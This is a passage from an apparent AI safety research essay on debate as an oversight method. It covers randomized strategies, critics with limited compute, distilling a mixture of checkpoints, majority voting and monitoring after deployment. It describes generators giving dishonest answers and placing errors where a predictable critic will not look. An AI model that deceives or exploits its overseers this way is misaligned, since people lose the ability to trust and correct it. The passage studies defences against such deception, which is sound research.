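A possible objection is that debate, unlike poker, doesn't need averaging. In the original proposal, the debaters take turns and their statements are public. With a fixed judge and a limit on length, this is a finite game with no hidden information, like chess. The last speaker can pick the statement most likely to win, the previous speaker can plan for that choice, and so on back to the opening answer. Each side therefore has an optimal strategy that never randomizes, so in principle one deterministic network could play perfectly.

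Irving and colleagues themselves point out two exceptions. One is simultaneous speech, which they suggest as a way to remove any advantage from speaking first or last. Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker has a significant advantage when debaters take turns. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, and in those with human judges, both sides therefore speak at the same time in each round. A debater then has to guess what the other will say, and a predictable debater may lose, as in rock-paper-scissors.

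The other exception is limited computing power, which can make a public game behave like one with hidden information. Suppose a generator writes a proof with ten steps, and the critic has time to check only one. If the critic always checks the same step, the generator can safely put an error in any other. A critic that picks a step at random finds the error one time in ten, wherever it is. If correct proofs always win and flawed ones lose only when the critic finds the error, then $g$ is 0.1 against the random critic and 0 against the predictable one. The generator doesn't need to randomize, since it can always write a correct proof, but it has a reason to write one only if the critic randomizes.

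Private reasoning makes this worse, because a critic that could read the generator's notes might see at once which step is wrong instead of guessing. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations for much the same reason. They expect this access to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily trivial to refute.

Even if a deterministic optimum exists, training may not find it. In such games, the regret theorem still applies only to the average, not to the last network. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for debate likewise covers the distribution of play over all of training. To rely on the last network, a developer needs a convergence result for the training method or a direct test.

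### When only the answers are used

When only the answering role is deployed, some errors that make a generator exploitable in the full game don't affect users. For example, a generator might always answer correctly but defend its answers badly.

It also lowers the limit on dishonest answers after distillation. The limit of 35% applies if the developer knows only that distillation added 0.05 to exploitability. Suppose instead that the developer measures the student's answers and finds that their distribution is on average within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the mixture's. The share of dishonest answers can then rise by at most 5 percentage points, from 10% to 15%. This holds even if the student is much worse than the mixture at rebuttals.

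Taking the most common answer, instead of drawing one at random, may help further. If the mixture answers each question dishonestly 10% of the time, and all correct answers count as the same answer, a majority vote is always right. But a mixture with the same average error rate could be wrong slightly more than half the time on almost 20% of questions and right on all the others. The vote would then be wrong on almost 20% of questions, about twice the error rate of a random draw. A developer can estimate how common such questions are by checking how often the checkpoints disagree, although checkpoints that share a mistake will agree on it.

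Without an opponent, the draw doesn't need to be secret either. A developer could pick one checkpoint at random and deploy it permanently, with the same *expected* error rate as the mixture. But if the mixture's 10% error rate comes from a few checkpoints that are always wrong, there is a 10% chance of deploying one of those.

A larger problem is that nothing corrects the model after deployment. Buhl and colleagues keep running debates on the agent's answers and actions while it works, and regularly retrain it on the results. Without that, they have no argument that the error rate will stay low when the questions change. Keeping a critic and a judge to check each answer takes less compute. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gives most of the benefit of a full debate when nobody is training the debaters. The critic's weaknesses would then matter again, because any wrong answer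 it reliably misses would get through.
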